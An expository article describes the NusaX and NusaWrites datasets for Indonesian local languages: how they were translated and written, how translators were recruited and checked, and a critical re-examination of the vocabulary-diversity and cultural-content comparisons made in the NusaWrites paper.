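# NusaX and NusaWrites: two datasets for Indonesia's local languages

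## Indonesia's local languages and the shortage of text

NusaX and NusaWrites are two collections of text in Indonesia's local languages. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, made them in 2022 and 2023 so that others could train and test software on languages with almost no usable digital text. Local languages are those of the country's regions or peoples, such as Javanese and Buginese, as distinct from Indonesian, the national language. For NusaX, translators put 1,000 Indonesian comments and reviews into ten local languages and English. For NusaWrites, speakers of local languages translated text and also wrote their own paragraphs, and the researchers compared the results with Wikipedia. The computer scientist Samuel Cahyawijaya worked on both.

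### Indonesian and the local languages

Indonesia has 273 million people on 17,508 islands and more than 700 languages, about a tenth of the world's total, according to *One Country, 700+ Languages* (Aji, Winata and colleagues, 2022). Only Papua New Guinea has more languages. Over 400 of Indonesia's languages belong to the Austronesian family, which extends from Madagascar to Polynesia. The others are the Papuan languages of the east.

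Estimates of how many Indonesian languages are endangered vary by source. The news service APSN (2026) reported the government language agency's 2024 figures, which list 718 languages and rate only 18 as safe. But the agency's categories, from safe to extinct, include only 84 languages in total, so most of the 718 seem to be unrated. Ethnologue, a reference catalogue of the world's languages, listed 440 as endangered in 2021.

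Indonesian grew out of Malay, which was already the language of trade and of Islam in the region's harbour towns when the first Europeans arrived. Malay got its first standard spelling and grammar in 1901, under Dutch rule. A youth congress proclaimed it the unifying language of Indonesia in 1928, and the Japanese occupiers in effect made it the national language by banning Dutch during the Second World War. Since independence it has been the main language of schools, mass media and government. Pepinsky, Abtahian and Cohn (2024) point out in *Urbanization, ethnic diversity, and language shift in Indonesia* that none of the large ethnic groups' traditional languages has official status or is mutually intelligible with Indonesian.

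Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2023) note in *NusaWrites* that most Indonesians are at least bilingual, speaking Indonesian and a local language. They mix the two in casual talk and on social media. Languages sometimes mix within a single word, as in *ngetag* ("to tag"), which joins a prefix from Betawi, a language of Jakarta, to an English verb.

Indonesian is also becoming more common at home. Many parents speak it to their children because they expect it to help the children in school and at work. The change is easiest to see in cities. *NusaX* (Winata, Aji and colleagues, 2022) describes Indonesian as replacing Acehnese and Toba Batak, both from Sumatra, in urban areas. Pepinsky and colleagues used a sample of more than 2.1 million people from the 2010 census to examine whether city life itself is responsible. In ethnically uniform regions, living in a town made little difference.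 Where ethnic groups mixed, people were more likely to speak Indonesian in both rural and urban areas, though the link was stronger in urban ones. One census cannot show change over time, but differences between generations can suggest it. In Aceh province, 2020 census figures published by the news agency ANTARA in *penggunaan bahasa daerah aceh mulai ditinggalkan generasi muda* show that 89.93% of people born before 1945 used a local language, compared with 64.36% of children aged two to nine.

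### How far the languages differ

Some local languages are close relatives of Indonesian, while others share little with it beyond a distant ancestor. The table shows one sentence in Indonesian and in four local languages, taken from Winata and colleagues' examples. The last column gives the BLEU score they got when they scored the unchanged Indonesian sentences of NusaX as if they were translations into each language. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short word sequences a text shares with a human translation.

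| Language | "Hundreds of houses in Medan are flooded" | BLEU of the unchanged Indonesian |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | ratusan rumah di Medan terendam banjir | – |
| Minangkabau | ratuihan rumah di Medan tarandam banjir | 18.10 |
| Javanese | atusan omah ing Medan kebanjiran | 9.29 |
| Toba Batak | marratus jabu di Medan na hona banji | 4.28 |
| Buginese | maddatu bola okko Medan nala lempe | 3.45 |

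English, on the same test, scores 0.56.

Minangkabau, which has about 6 million speakers, mainly in West Sumatra, is closely related to Indonesian. Linguists class it as a kind of Malay, and 55% of its words overlap with Indonesian in a bilingual dictionary that researchers compiled by hand, but a speaker of Indonesian does not understand it. Buginese, from Sulawesi, has about as many speakers but shares hardly any words with Indonesian. Toba Batak shares almost as few, and its grammar is different too. It puts the verb first, and its verb system resembles those of Philippine languages.

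Javanese falls between these in vocabulary, but its speakers also choose among levels of the language according to the listener's social status and age, how closely the two are related, and how well they know each other. *Ngoko* is the everyday level, and *Krama* is the polite one used with elders and people of higher standing. The levels use different words. In eastern Java, "I" is *aku* in Ngoko and *kulo* in Krama, and "not" is *gak* in Ngoko and *mboten* in Krama. Not every Javanese speaker understands Krama, and the number who can use it is falling because people now tend to switch to Indonesian on formal occasions. Translating a restaurant review into Javanese therefore requires choosing how politely the reviewer speaks.

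Differences between dialects make the shortage of text worse. "How" is *priwe* in western Javanese, *piye* in central and *yo'opo* in eastern, and a study cited by Aji and colleagues found that more than half the vocabulary can differ between cities in central and eastern Java. Spelling also varies, because these languages are mainly spoken and most have no established written standard. Javanese speakers write "what" as *apa* or *opo* and pronounce both the same way. Javanese and Sundanese do have standard rules for converting their older scripts into Roman letters, but few people know or follow them. Software that treats every spelling as a separate word has to learn the same word several times, so it learns less from the little text available.

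### Many speakers, little text

A corpus is a collection of texts used to study language or train language software. Researchers usually measure its size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, counted each time they occur. CC-100, a large corpus of web text, has 22.7 billion words of Indonesian and 24 million of Javanese. That is more than nine hundred times as much text for Indonesian, which has a little over twice as many speakers (198 million, compared with 84 million for Javanese).

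Javanese and Italian have comparable numbers of speakers, but in late 2021 Wikipedia had more than 3 GB of articles in Italian and less than 50 MB in Javanese. Sundanese, with 34 million speakers, had less than 25 MB, while European languages with similar numbers of speakers had over 1.5 GB.

Text in the local languages is scarce mostly because people use these languages for conversation, which isn't written down. They read the news, deal with the government and learn to write in Indonesian. News sites are a standard source of clean text for other languages, but they are of little help here because nearly all of them publish in Indonesian.

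Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text and little labelled data, meaning texts that people have marked with the answer a program should learn, such as whether a review is positive or negative. An extremely low-resource language has almost none of either, however many people speak it. Of the 12 languages in NusaWrites, Cahyawijaya and colleagues class Javanese and Sundanese as low-resource and the other ten as extremely low-resource, including Madurese, which has 7 million speakers. They also state that five of the 12 had no public corpora: Ambonese Malay, Bima, Makassarese, Musi and Rejang. This may be too strong for Musi, because Aji and colleagues had already mentioned a dataset for detecting abusive language that included tweets in Musi.

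Some evidence suggests that speakers want the software such data would make possible. In *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?*, Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues (2025) analysed 811 valid responses from speakers of 70 languages. Of six technologies, respondents rated information retrieval and machine translation most important, and they most often asked for translation from a local language into Indonesian. The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, because the researchers recruited through their professional networks, which included language teachers and local-language ambassadors, and nearly all respondents used a computer or phone daily. Al Kautsar and colleagues name the lack of data as the biggest obstacle to building such software.

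### Three ways to obtain text

Scraping, the cheapest method, can only collect text that people have already published online. When Cahyawijaya and colleagues wrote NusaWrites, Wikipedia existed in just 11 of the local languages. Minangkabau, Javanese and Sundanese had around 100,000 articles each. The other eight had fewer than about 10,000, and some of these, especially Buginese, were full of boilerplate. A multilingual corpus of Bible translations covers 14 other local languages, but these have far fewer speakers, about 40,000 on average.

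Scraping the wider web also requires software that can identify languages, which works better on some dialects than on others. Aji and colleagues had native speakers translate 29 simple sentences into several varieties of Javanese and ran three language-identification tools on them. CLD3, the most accurate, recognised 24 of the sentences in everyday central Javanese and 16 in everyday eastern Javanese. The test is tiny, but Aji and colleagues plausibly suggest that the tools were trained on Javanese Wikipedia, whose writers use the central dialect or Krama. A corpus built with these tools would then contain too little eastern Javanese, and its size would not reveal the gap.

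The cultural content of scraped text depends on its publisher's aims. People use these languages for everyday conversation, where the scientific terms and foreign place names found in an encyclopedia seldom come up.

Translation gets around the lack of published text. Researchers hire annotators, people paid to translate, write, label or check texts for a dataset, to translate existing sentences into their own language. If annotators in several languages work from the same sentences, the result is a parallel corpus, in which each sentence appears in every language. Translation software learns from this kind of text, which scattered web pages and freely written paragraphs do not supply. However, translations keep the subject matter of their source, so sentences translated from English are about the places, brands and worries of English speakers. Winata and colleagues started from Indonesian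 so that the topics and names would mean something to speakers of the local languages. That helps, but someone translating an Indonesian hotel review into Buginese must still keep to what the reviewer wrote and cannot add anything Buginese. The wording can suffer too, because translators tend to carry over habits of the source language.

In paragraph writing, researchers ask native speakers to write original paragraphs on set topics. The writers aren't translating a source sentence, so they choose their own wording and details, such as which dish or whose wedding to describe. Paragraph writing should therefore yield more local culture than translation or scraping. However, some of that cultural content, such as paragraphs about traditional dances, may be there because the researchers put the topic on their list.

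### The two projects

Winata and colleagues released version 1.0 of NusaX, the earlier of the two datasets, in May 2022, along with a preprint. (*Nusa* is short for Nusantara, a name for the Indonesian archipelago.) It covers Acehnese, Balinese, Banjarese, Buginese, Javanese, Madurese, Minangkabau, Ngaju, Sundanese and Toba Batak. Parallel corpora with local languages already existed, including one of 16,000 sentences for Indonesian and Minangkabau, but they describe NusaX as the first to cover these ten together. They intended it for machine translation and for sentiment analysis, in which a program decides whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The dataset also includes Indonesian and English, which makes 12 languages and 132 translation directions.

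The paper has 14 authors, and a note marks the first seven as equal contributors: Genta Indra Winata, Alham Fikri Aji, Cahyawijaya, Rahmad Mahendra, Fajri Koto, Ade Romadhony and Kemal Kurniawan. Winata, Aji and colleagues (2023) presented the conference version under the same title in May 2023 at EACL, the conference of the European chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics, in Dubrovnik. It was one of ten papers that won an outstanding paper award there, and the committee named two others best long paper, according to EACL's *Best Paper Awards* (2023).

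*NusaCrowd* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2022), a larger project that came between NusaX and NusaWrites, gathered 137 existing datasets in Indonesian and 18 regional languages. It provided standard loading programs for 118 of them and released 14 that had not been public. About three quarters of the datasets were Indonesian text, so most of the work on local languages remained to be done.

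NusaWrites followed in 2023. It compares scraping, translation and paragraph writing as ways of building a corpus, and turns the new texts into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers can compare language models. The translated part, NusaTranslation, has 72,444 sentences in 11 local languages. NusaParagraph, which native speakers wrote from scratch, has 57,409 paragraphs in 10. Together they cover Ambonese Malay, Batak, Betawi, Bima, Buginese, Javanese, Madurese, Makassarese, Minangkabau, Musi, Rejang and Sundanese. The paper has 18 authors, with Cahyawijaya, Holy Lovenia and Fajri Koto as equal first authors. It won the Resource Award at IJCNLP-AACL, a conference held in Bali that November, according to HKUST's *Prof. Pascale FUNG's Team Won Resource Award and Area Chair Award* (2023).

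NusaX and NusaWrites together cover 16 local languages, counting Batak once. All are Austronesian, so no Papuan languages are included. Cahyawijaya and colleagues chose only languages with roughly half a million speakers or more and left smaller ones for later work.

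## How the translations and paragraphs were produced

### The sentences behind NusaX

The 1,000 sentences of NusaX come from SmSA, a sentiment dataset of Indonesian comments and reviews. *Improving Bi-LSTM Performance for Indonesian Sentiment Analysis Using Paragraph Vector* (Purwarianti and Crisdayanti, 2020) describes it as a set of posts that Indonesian linguists marked as positive or negative, collected from Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, TripAdvisor and the restaurant sites Zomato and Qraved. People wrote about food, online shopping, booking apps, social events and politics. For example, one person wanted to drink a whole carton of strawberry milk alone, and a satisfied customer got a refund through Tokopedia, an Indonesian online marketplace.

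Winata and colleagues used the version of SmSA described in *IndoNLU* (Wilie, Vincentio and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for Indonesian. This version adds a third label, neutral, and has 11,000 texts for training and another 1,760 for validation and testing. The NusaX team considered other datasets, including one of hotel reviews, but preferred SmSA because its topics were varied and their own labels for a small random sample agreed with the existing ones.

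They then read the sentences and removed abusive language and personal information. The dataset's data statement, a document that describes how and from whom the data came, lists eight questions for this stage:

- Is the sentiment label correct?
- Does the sentence contain more than one sentiment?
- Does it discriminate against a race, religion or other protected group?
- Does it attack an individual, or is it abusive?
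- Is it politically charged?
- Is it too centred on Bandung, the capital of West Java, or on the Sundanese, the main ethnic group there?
- Will it be difficult to translate into the local languages?
- Does it contain misspellings?

Sentences that failed the filtering could be edited or dropped, but Winata and colleagues do not report how many were. The filtering is described as coming before the sampling in their paper, but after it in the data statement. They sampled within each label to control the mix, which gave 383 negative, 378 positive and 239 neutral sentences. The mix is the same for every language because they all share the same sentences.

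### Translators and rules

The team hired at least two native speakers for each local language. Candidates had to have finished secondary school and to report that they were fluent. They first translated three samples, then read other candidates' samples in the same language and said whether they could understand them. This second step tested dialect as much as skill, because two good translators from different districts may use different words. Those who passed had two hours of training in the annotation system. Translators into English instead needed at least 6.5 on the IELTS or 600 on the paper version of TOEFL.

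The data statement lists 28 translators in total, although its counts for the separate languages add up to 30. Most of those who described themselves were in their twenties, and many were students, teachers or office workers. The others included an Acehnese farmer, a Buginese man who ran an Islamic boarding school, and a Ngaju woman aged 50 or older who was a homemaker.

Translators had to follow three rules: keep the sentiment, keep all the information, and leave the names of people, organisations and places as they were unless the local language had its own. The rule about sentiment saved a great deal of work. If a negative review stays negative in Madurese, the original label still holds and nobody has to label the Madurese version. The flooded houses of Medan show the rules at work in three more languages:

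- Acehnese: *Meureutoh rumoh di Medan keunong ie raya*
- Ngaju: *Ratusan huma hong medan lelep awi banjir*
- Sundanese: *Ratusan bumi di medan karendem banjir*

The city and the hundreds of houses appear in all three translations. Ngaju and Sundanese use the same word for "flood" as Indonesian, *banjir*, while the Acehnese version uses *ie raya*.

A fourth rule at first asked NusaX translators to reproduce informal spelling. Purwarianti and Crisdayanti mention deleting emoticons and normalising words, but plenty of informal spelling remained in the sentences. For example, an Indonesian writer may stretch *kangen* ("to miss someone") to *kangeeeen*, but stretching the Minangkabau equivalent, *taragak*, to *taragaaaak* can sound unnatural. Typing errors were also hard to carry over. The team dropped the rule because they had no good way to judge whether a translator had followed it.

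### What the checkers changed

Within each language, translators checked each other's work, and the corrected versions went into the dataset. To test whether the checkers were paying attention, the team deleted a random run of words from 5% of the sentences and expected the checkers to notice and repair the gaps. This is a sensible test, but the paper doesn't report how many gaps they caught.

To analyse the corrections, Winata and colleagues took 100 edited translations in each of three languages that team members speak and sorted the changes by type. One sentence could have several types of change, so the columns add up to more than 100.

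| Type of change | Balinese | Sundanese | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, punctuation, number formats | 31 | 14 | 42 |
| Different spelling of the same word | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Local word in place of leftover Indonesian | 22 | 55 | 10 |
| Rewording of a word or phrase | 67 | 65 | 61 |
| Major change | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Most edits swapped a word for a synonym or changed part of a word. Only four of the 300 sentences needed a major change, which is good evidence that these translators understood the text. The spelling changes were mostly a matter of taste, since native speakers use both forms and the checker preferred one.

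Sundanese stands out because in 55 of the 100 sentences the translator had left in Indonesian words that have Sundanese equivalents. Winata and colleagues suspect the reason is that Sundanese speakers regularly mix in Indonesian and have adopted many of its words. If so, some of the corrections made the text purer than everyday Sundanese. That may suit a translation dataset, where the two languages ought to be distinct, but the corrections also involve a choice about what counts as Sundanese.

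The sample contains only sentences that a checker had changed, so it can't show how often translators made mistakes or how many mistakes checkers missed. It also leaves out the seven other languages, some of which the team was less able to check. Winata and colleagues acknowledge that fluency was self-declared and that they could verify it only in languages they speak themselves.

They name two further weaknesses. The translations may carry over Indonesian wording, a problem known as translationese. And where a language has several dialects, the dataset includes only the one the translators spoke. The Javanese is in the Matraman dialect, the Buginese is in the Sidrap dialect, and the Madurese is in the dialect of Situbondo, a town on Java rather than on the island of Madura. A program's results on the Madurese text therefore measure how well it handles only that dialect.

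### The word list and the search for translators

NusaX also includes a small bilingual lexicon. The team chose 400 words from an Indonesian sentiment lexicon and had two annotators per language translate each word in every way they could think of. Merging the two lists gave between 800 and 1,600 word pairs for each language, or two to four translations per Indonesian word. The team also added entries from PanLex, a large multilingual dictionary database. Researchers can use the lexicon to produce extra training text by substituting words, and to test whether a model represents words with the same meaning in similar ways.

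Finding translators was harder than writing rules for them. Mechanical Turk, the usual online marketplace for this kind of work, does not support these languages, so the team searched campus forums, the forum of Indonesia's association for computational linguistics and a community of Indonesian polyglots. They wanted to cover as many languages as possible, and NusaX includes the ten for which they found two translators. The selection therefore partly reflects who was online and well connected. Internet access varies widely across the country, and holding a workshop would have meant paying for travel between islands.

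The team communicated with translators over WhatsApp and collected their work in spreadsheets. Some translators used their phones, because they had no laptop or because a phone keyboard made accented letters easier to type. One printed the spreadsheet, wrote the translations by hand and sent back a photograph. Others stopped answering because of their studies or jobs, and the team had to replace them.

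### Does an Indonesian source keep the topics local?

Winata and colleagues chose an Indonesian source over an English one to keep the topics relevant to speakers of the local languages. This seems reasonable, because a complaint about Tokopedia is more likely to make sense to a reader in Banda Aceh than one about an American retailer. Starting from Indonesian must also have made translators easier to recruit, since they did not need good English.

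But what matters to Indonesians in general is not the same as what matters in a particular region, and the filters may have widened the gap. There was good reason for the question about Bandung and the Sundanese, since a review full of Bandung street names is of little use to a Ngaju translator, but such a review is also about as local as SmSA could get for Sundanese speakers. SmSA covered politics, so the question about politically charged sentences probably removed some too, and disputes over a mayor or a land sale are part of local life. Some sentences will have been hard to translate only because they were garbled or full of slang, but others may have named a dish or custom found in only one region.

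This is an inference from the questions. Without a count of the rejected sentences, the effect could be anywhere from negligible to substantial. The inference fits the dataset's purpose, because a sentence in a parallel corpus has to work in every language, and the safest subjects are those that all the translators share. The finished text seems to favor such subjects. *Enak*, "tasty", is one of the most frequent words in the Indonesian version, along with words like "and" and "not". Comparing the 1,000 sentences with the whole of SmSA would show how much regional content the selection removed.

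### Recruiting for NusaWrites

NusaWrites was a much larger project than NusaX, and its organisers were stricter about whom they hired. They looked for people with relevant education or experience and a good grasp of the structure of their language, and set a test of three questions for each task. The test result counted most, followed by employment status and education. Cahyawijaya and colleagues report that 127 of 892 applicants qualified and 83 agreed to take part. Some later withdrew, so recruitment continued throughout the project.

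The number of applicants varied widely by language. Javanese had 319 and Sundanese 217, together about 60% of the total. Madurese had only 29, despite its millions of speakers. Makassarese and Buginese had 45 between them, and the team found only one eligible Buginese candidate who was willing to take part, so NusaWrites has no Buginese translations.

### Translating tweets and hotel reviews

NusaTranslation, the translated part, uses two existing Indonesian datasets in full. One has 5,048 tweets and hotel reviews labelled positive or negative. Koto, Rahimi and colleagues (2020) explain in *IndoLEM and IndoBERT* that the hotel reviews originally had a separate rating for each aspect of the hotel. They labelled each review according to whether it had more positive or negative ratings, and discarded ties. The reviews come from AiryRooms, a hotel-booking platform, and from the public collection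 that the NusaX team had passed over in favour of SmSA. The other dataset has 4,401 tweets labelled with one of five emotions: anger, fear, happiness, love or sadness.

Together these make 9,449 texts. Translators translated all of them into seven languages and about a sixth of them into four others. They followed the NusaX rules on sentiment, names and completeness, with the sentiment rule extended to cover emotion. The rule about reproducing informal spelling was again dropped. Checkers also looked for words that a translator had skipped. Each translator received between 1,000 and 3,000 texts, with a target of 500 a week. The organisers had planned for two to six weeks, but the work took nine because some translators missed their targets or were absent.

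| Language | NusaTranslation (sentences) | NusaParagraph (paragraphs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambonese Malay | 1,574 | – |
| Batak | 9,449 | 4,908 |
| Betawi | 9,449 | 9,755 |
| Bima | 1,579 | – |
| Buginese | – | 1,000 |
| Javanese | 9,449 | 10,188 |
| Madurese | 9,449 | 5,211 |
| Makassarese | 9,449 | 5,471 |
| Minangkabau | 9,449 | 8,608 |
| Musi | 1,574 | 1,474 |
| Rejang | 1,574 | 1,200 |
| Sundanese | 9,449 | 9,594 |
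| Total | 72,444 | 57,409 |

"Batak" in this table refers to a group of related languages. The annotators came from the Toba and Mandailing Batak, whose languages are distinct but belong to the same southern branch, and the corpus labels both "Batak". NusaX has only Toba Batak.

### Writing paragraphs on set topics

For NusaParagraph, native speakers wrote paragraphs using a spreadsheet of topics and subtopics. The organisers supplied the list so that writers would not have to think up subjects, and made it broad to encourage a wide vocabulary. Under "Culture & Heritage" a writer might describe a traditional dance, and under "Sports" a favourite exercise from childhood. "Everyday Life" includes village life. Seven of the topics are emotions, and the anger topic includes being stuck in a traffic jam.

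The main text of the paper gives 20 topics with 20 subtopics each, or 400 in all, but the list in the appendix has 19 topics, mostly with ten subtopics each, and 195 subtopics in total. Only ten of these are under heritage. A few others, such as the history of the writer's home town, also require local knowledge. Many, such as washing machines, panda conservation and the fear of needles, are not specific to Indonesia, so any local detail had to come from the writer.

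Each paragraph had to be at least 100 words long, keep to its subtopic and avoid defaming public bodies or revealing sensitive details about individuals. Writers also labelled each one as narration, description, argumentation, persuasion or exposition. Each writer produced 100 to 160 paragraphs a week over about 15 weeks. Checkers read the new paragraphs two or three times a week, and everyone met online every two weeks to go over mistakes.

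Writers were supposed to use only the local language, apart from names, but checkers accepted a paragraph if less than 30% of its words were Indonesian. They judged this by skimming. The limit would have been hard to apply exactly to Minangkabau or Betawi, which share much of their vocabulary with Indonesian.

To detect copying, checkers put some of the paragraphs into a search engine to look for similar text online. A program then compared every pair of paragraphs using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The program divided this distance by the average length of the two paragraphs, and the writer had to revise if the result was below 30%. For two paragraphs of 600 characters each, that means fewer than 180 changes.

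These checks should catch a writer who copies a web page or submits nearly the same paragraph twice, but two paragraphs that follow the same outline in different words can pass. A writer could also translate an Indonesian article into Madurese, and a search for the Madurese text would probably not find the original. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but the claim that the paragraphs are original depends partly on trusting the writers.

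The paper also gives inconsistent counts of the paragraphs. The main text gives 57,409, the same total that Cahyawijaya and colleagues give for the released dataset. The appendix gives a total of 56,395, but its counts for each language add up to 57,054. Those counts include 44 paragraphs in Ambonese Malay, which is not in the released dataset. The appendix may describe an earlier version of the collection. The differences are too small to affect any conclusion about the corpus as a whole.

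The number of writers matters more. At the set pace, one person working the full 15 weeks would write 1,500 to 2,400 paragraphs, more than the entire Buginese, Rejang or Musi collection. The team found only one willing and eligible Buginese candidate, so the 1,000 Buginese paragraphs probably all come from one writer and reflect that person's vocabulary, dialect and interests.

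## What the comparison of translation, writing and Wikipedia found

In the abstract of NusaWrites, Cahyawijaya and colleagues claim that paragraphs by native speakers have "superior quality in terms of lexical diversity and cultural content". Lexical diversity is the variety of a text's vocabulary. Others have repeated the claim. *NusaBERT* (2024), a paper on a language model for Indonesian and the local languages, cites NusaWrites as showing that paragraph writing is the most promising way to build a good, culturally relevant corpus.

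The comparison covers Buginese, Javanese, Madurese, Minangkabau and Sundanese, though Buginese has no translations. The corpora differ greatly in size. In Javanese, the translations contain about 210,000 words, the paragraphs 1.1 million and Wikipedia 8.5 million. Cahyawijaya and colleagues therefore looked for measures that depend little on length. Their results give good reasons to prefer either handmade corpus to Wikipedia, but very little reason to prefer writing to translation.

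### Variety of vocabulary

The simplest measure of lexical diversity is the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words keep coming back and new ones turn up less often. A long corpus would therefore score worse than a short one by the same writer. Three other measures avoid this problem:

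- **MATTR**, the moving-average type-token ratio, moves a window of fixed length along the text one word at a time and averages the ratios. With a four-word window, the example gives "the cat saw the" (3/4) and "cat saw the dog" (4/4), for a mean of 0.875.
- **MSTTR**, the mean segmental type-token ratio, cuts the text into separate segments of equal length and averages their ratios.
- **MTLD**, the measure of textual lexical diversity, reads along the text until the ratio falls to a set threshold, then starts again from the next word. The score is the average number of words this takes.

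Cahyawijaya and colleagues used windows and segments of 20 words, and an MTLD threshold of 0.72.

In Javanese and Sundanese, all three corpora scored almost the same, with the translations slightly ahead. In Minangkabau, Wikipedia was slightly ahead. In Madurese, both handmade corpora scored higher than Wikipedia. The translations scored a little higher than the paragraphs, but the difference was not statistically significant on MATTR or MTLD. Buginese was the only language in which the paragraphs scored highest by a wide margin, and there they were compared only with Wikipedia.

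Most of the other differences were statistically significant, but with hundreds of thousands of words, even a trivial difference will pass a significance test. Cahyawijaya and colleagues also caution that ratios of this kind may behave differently on translated text.

The paragraphs may still have a wider vocabulary despite the near-tie. The organisers set many topics to bring in more words, but a 20-word window cannot detect whether this worked. If a writer uses fishing terms in one paragraph and wedding terms in the next, the score stays about the same, because the measure rarely compares words from different paragraphs. Counting the different words in equally large samples of each corpus would better test whether the topic list widened the vocabulary.

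Nor does a high score mean that a text is good. These are the scores for the Wikipedias, with the two ratios multiplied by 100:

| Wikipedia | MATTR | MSTTR | MTLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buginese | 79.81 | 80.12 | 28.61 |
| Javanese | 89.18 | 88.19 | 58.94 |
| Madurese | 89.88 | 90.53 | 67.21 |
| Indonesian | 89.88 | 90.11 | 83.82 |
| Minangkabau | 94.23 | 92.12 | 80.86 |
| Sundanese | 94.47 | 88.92 | 70.12 |

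Minangkabau Wikipedia scores higher than Indonesian Wikipedia on both ratios, even though about one in fifty of its words is "asteroid". A page that lists the scientific names of a beetle's order, family and genus scores well because it repeats almost no words within a span of 20. The two Sundanese ratios are also oddly far apart, since a moving window and separate segments of the same length should give nearly the same average over millions of words.

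### French communes in Buginese Wikipedia

Buginese Wikipedia scores badly because much of it is one sentence repeated with different place names. Wikilangs' *Comprehensive Research Report & Full Ablation Study*, part of a project that builds small language tools from every edition of Wikipedia, counted 358,170 words in the Buginese edition. The most frequent are *ri* ("in"), *komun* ("commune") and *déparetema* ("department"). *Perancis* ("France") occurs 12,636 times. The 100 most common words make up 83.1% of the text.

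A sample in Wikilangs' *Buginese* shows the pattern: *Pujols iyanaritu séuwa komun ri déparetema Gironde ri Perancis*, or "Pujols is a commune in the department of Gironde in France". A "see also" line follows, beginning *Ita to komun ri*. The 13 words quoted include *ri* three times and *komun* twice, so ten are different, and the ratio of different words to total words is 0.77. The next article follows the same pattern for another French commune.

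The Buginese result is real, but the comparison was with templated text. Almost any text by a fluent speaker would have done better, including a translation.

### English loan words

Cahyawijaya and colleagues used loan words (words taken from another language) as one sign of cultural relevance, reasoning that a text full of foreign terms is probably about foreign things. For each corpus, they took the 200 most frequent words that also appear in an English word list, added known English loans in Indonesian, and picked out the loans by hand. They left out loans from Indonesian because it shares too much vocabulary with the local languages for borrowed words to be distinguished from those inherited from a common ancestor.

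NusaWrites reports that loanwords make up about 0.1% of the paragraphs, about 1% of the translations, and between 5% and 15% of the Minangkabau, Sundanese and Buginese Wikipedias.

The tenfold gap between translations and paragraphs comes mainly from hotel reviews, which were among the source texts for the translations. Six items account for about 0.8% of the words in each of the four translated languages: "ac" (air conditioning), "wifi", "airy", "hotel", "tv" and "hp" (short for "handphone", a mobile phone). "Airy" comes from the name of the booking platform AiryRooms and only looks like an English loan. A Javanese speaker writing an original review of the same hotel would probably use "ac" and "wifi" as well, so the gap reflects the choice of source text much more than any effect of translating.

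The Buginese paragraphs are an exception to the 0.1% figure. Their listed loanwords make up about 2.6% of the text, more than in any of the translations. "Media" occurs 683 times in 1,000 paragraphs and "hp" 535 times. Since one person probably wrote all of these paragraphs, the high share may only reflect what that person liked to write about.

Another reason the Wikipedia figures are high is that many of the listed words are not English loans. Nearly all the Buginese words are names of French departments, such as Somme, Manche and Dordogne. The 50 most common words on the Minangkabau list already make up about 18.5% of the text, more than the 15% that Cahyawijaya and colleagues give as the upper end. Many of them are Latin names of animal groups, such as *Arthropoda* and *Cerambycidae*, the longhorn beetles. The Sundanese list includes "apollo" and "amor", which are groups of asteroids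 that pass near the Earth. The lists are still a good argument against training software on these Wikipedias, because the text bears little resemblance to how anyone speaks Minangkabau or Sundanese.

Javanese Wikipedia does not fit the pattern. Its listed words come to about 1.1%, close to the figure for the Javanese translations. The list begins with "the", "of" and "and", which presumably come from English titles and references.

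Cahyawijaya and colleagues also checked how many of the distinct words in each corpus appear in English and Indonesian word lists. The paragraphs tended to overlap least with both. This is the paper's best evidence for writing over translation, and it makes sense because only a translator works from an Indonesian sentence. However, corpus size may explain some of the difference. The corpus of Javanese paragraphs is about five times as long as the corpus of Javanese translations, and longer corpora contain more rare words and misspellings that are not in any word list.

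### Words from Indonesian life

For the opposite test, Cahyawijaya and colleagues chose 15 words that belong to life in Indonesia and counted how often they appeared. The foods are Indomie (a brand of instant noodles), *rendang*, *tempe*, *gule* and *sate*. The transport words are *angkot* (a shared minibus), *ojol* (a motorcycle taxi ordered by app) and Gojek (a company that offers such rides). The others include *doa* ("prayer"), *gaib* ("supernatural") and *bule* (slang for a white foreigner).

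NusaWrites concludes that these words are notably more common in both handmade corpora than in Wikipedia. That is correct, but the percentages in the preprint's appendix do not always show it. For Javanese, the appendix gives 0.0647% for Wikipedia, 0.0625% for the translations and 0.0332% for the paragraphs, which would put Wikipedia first.

The percentages are wrong because they use the wrong corpus sizes. Javanese Wikipedia has about 8.5 million words, since the preprint's list of loan words gives 22,125 occurrences of "the" as 0.26% of the corpus. But the 0.0647% given for its 723 local words implies a corpus of about 1.1 million words, which is the size of the Javanese paragraph corpus. The percentages for the other Wikipedias have the same error. The percentages for the translations also use the sizes of the paragraph corpora, but are off by one language, so the Javanese count is divided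 by the size of the Buginese paragraphs, the Madurese count by that of the Javanese paragraphs, and so on.

The next table gives corrected rates per 100,000 words, with the raw counts in brackets. These rates do not appear in the paper and were recalculated from the preprint's raw counts and the corpus sizes implied by its word lists.

| Language | Translations | Paragraphs | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
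| Javanese | 35 (74) | 33 (371) | 9 (723) |
| Madurese | 36 (75) | 48 (273) | 6 (6) |
| Minangkabau | 58 (124) | 39 (373) | 2 (307) |
| Sundanese | 58 (122) | 55 (614) | 6 (323) |

The rate is roughly 0.03% to 0.06% in both handmade corpora and below 0.01% in every Wikipedia. The correction makes the case against Wikipedia much stronger than the printed figures did, but it doesn't strengthen the case for writing over translation. With the four languages combined, the rate is 47 per 100,000 words in the translations and 43 in the paragraphs. The paragraphs have a clearly higher rate only in Madurese.

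These counts are too small and uneven to support fine distinctions. The four sets of translations are not independent, because they come from the same Indonesian sentences. Gojek, for example, occurs 15, 13, 15 and 14 times in them. In the Sundanese paragraphs, *angkot* accounts for 254 of the 614 occurrences, and riding public transport was one of the assigned subtopics. Without that word, the Sundanese rate would fall from 55 to 32.

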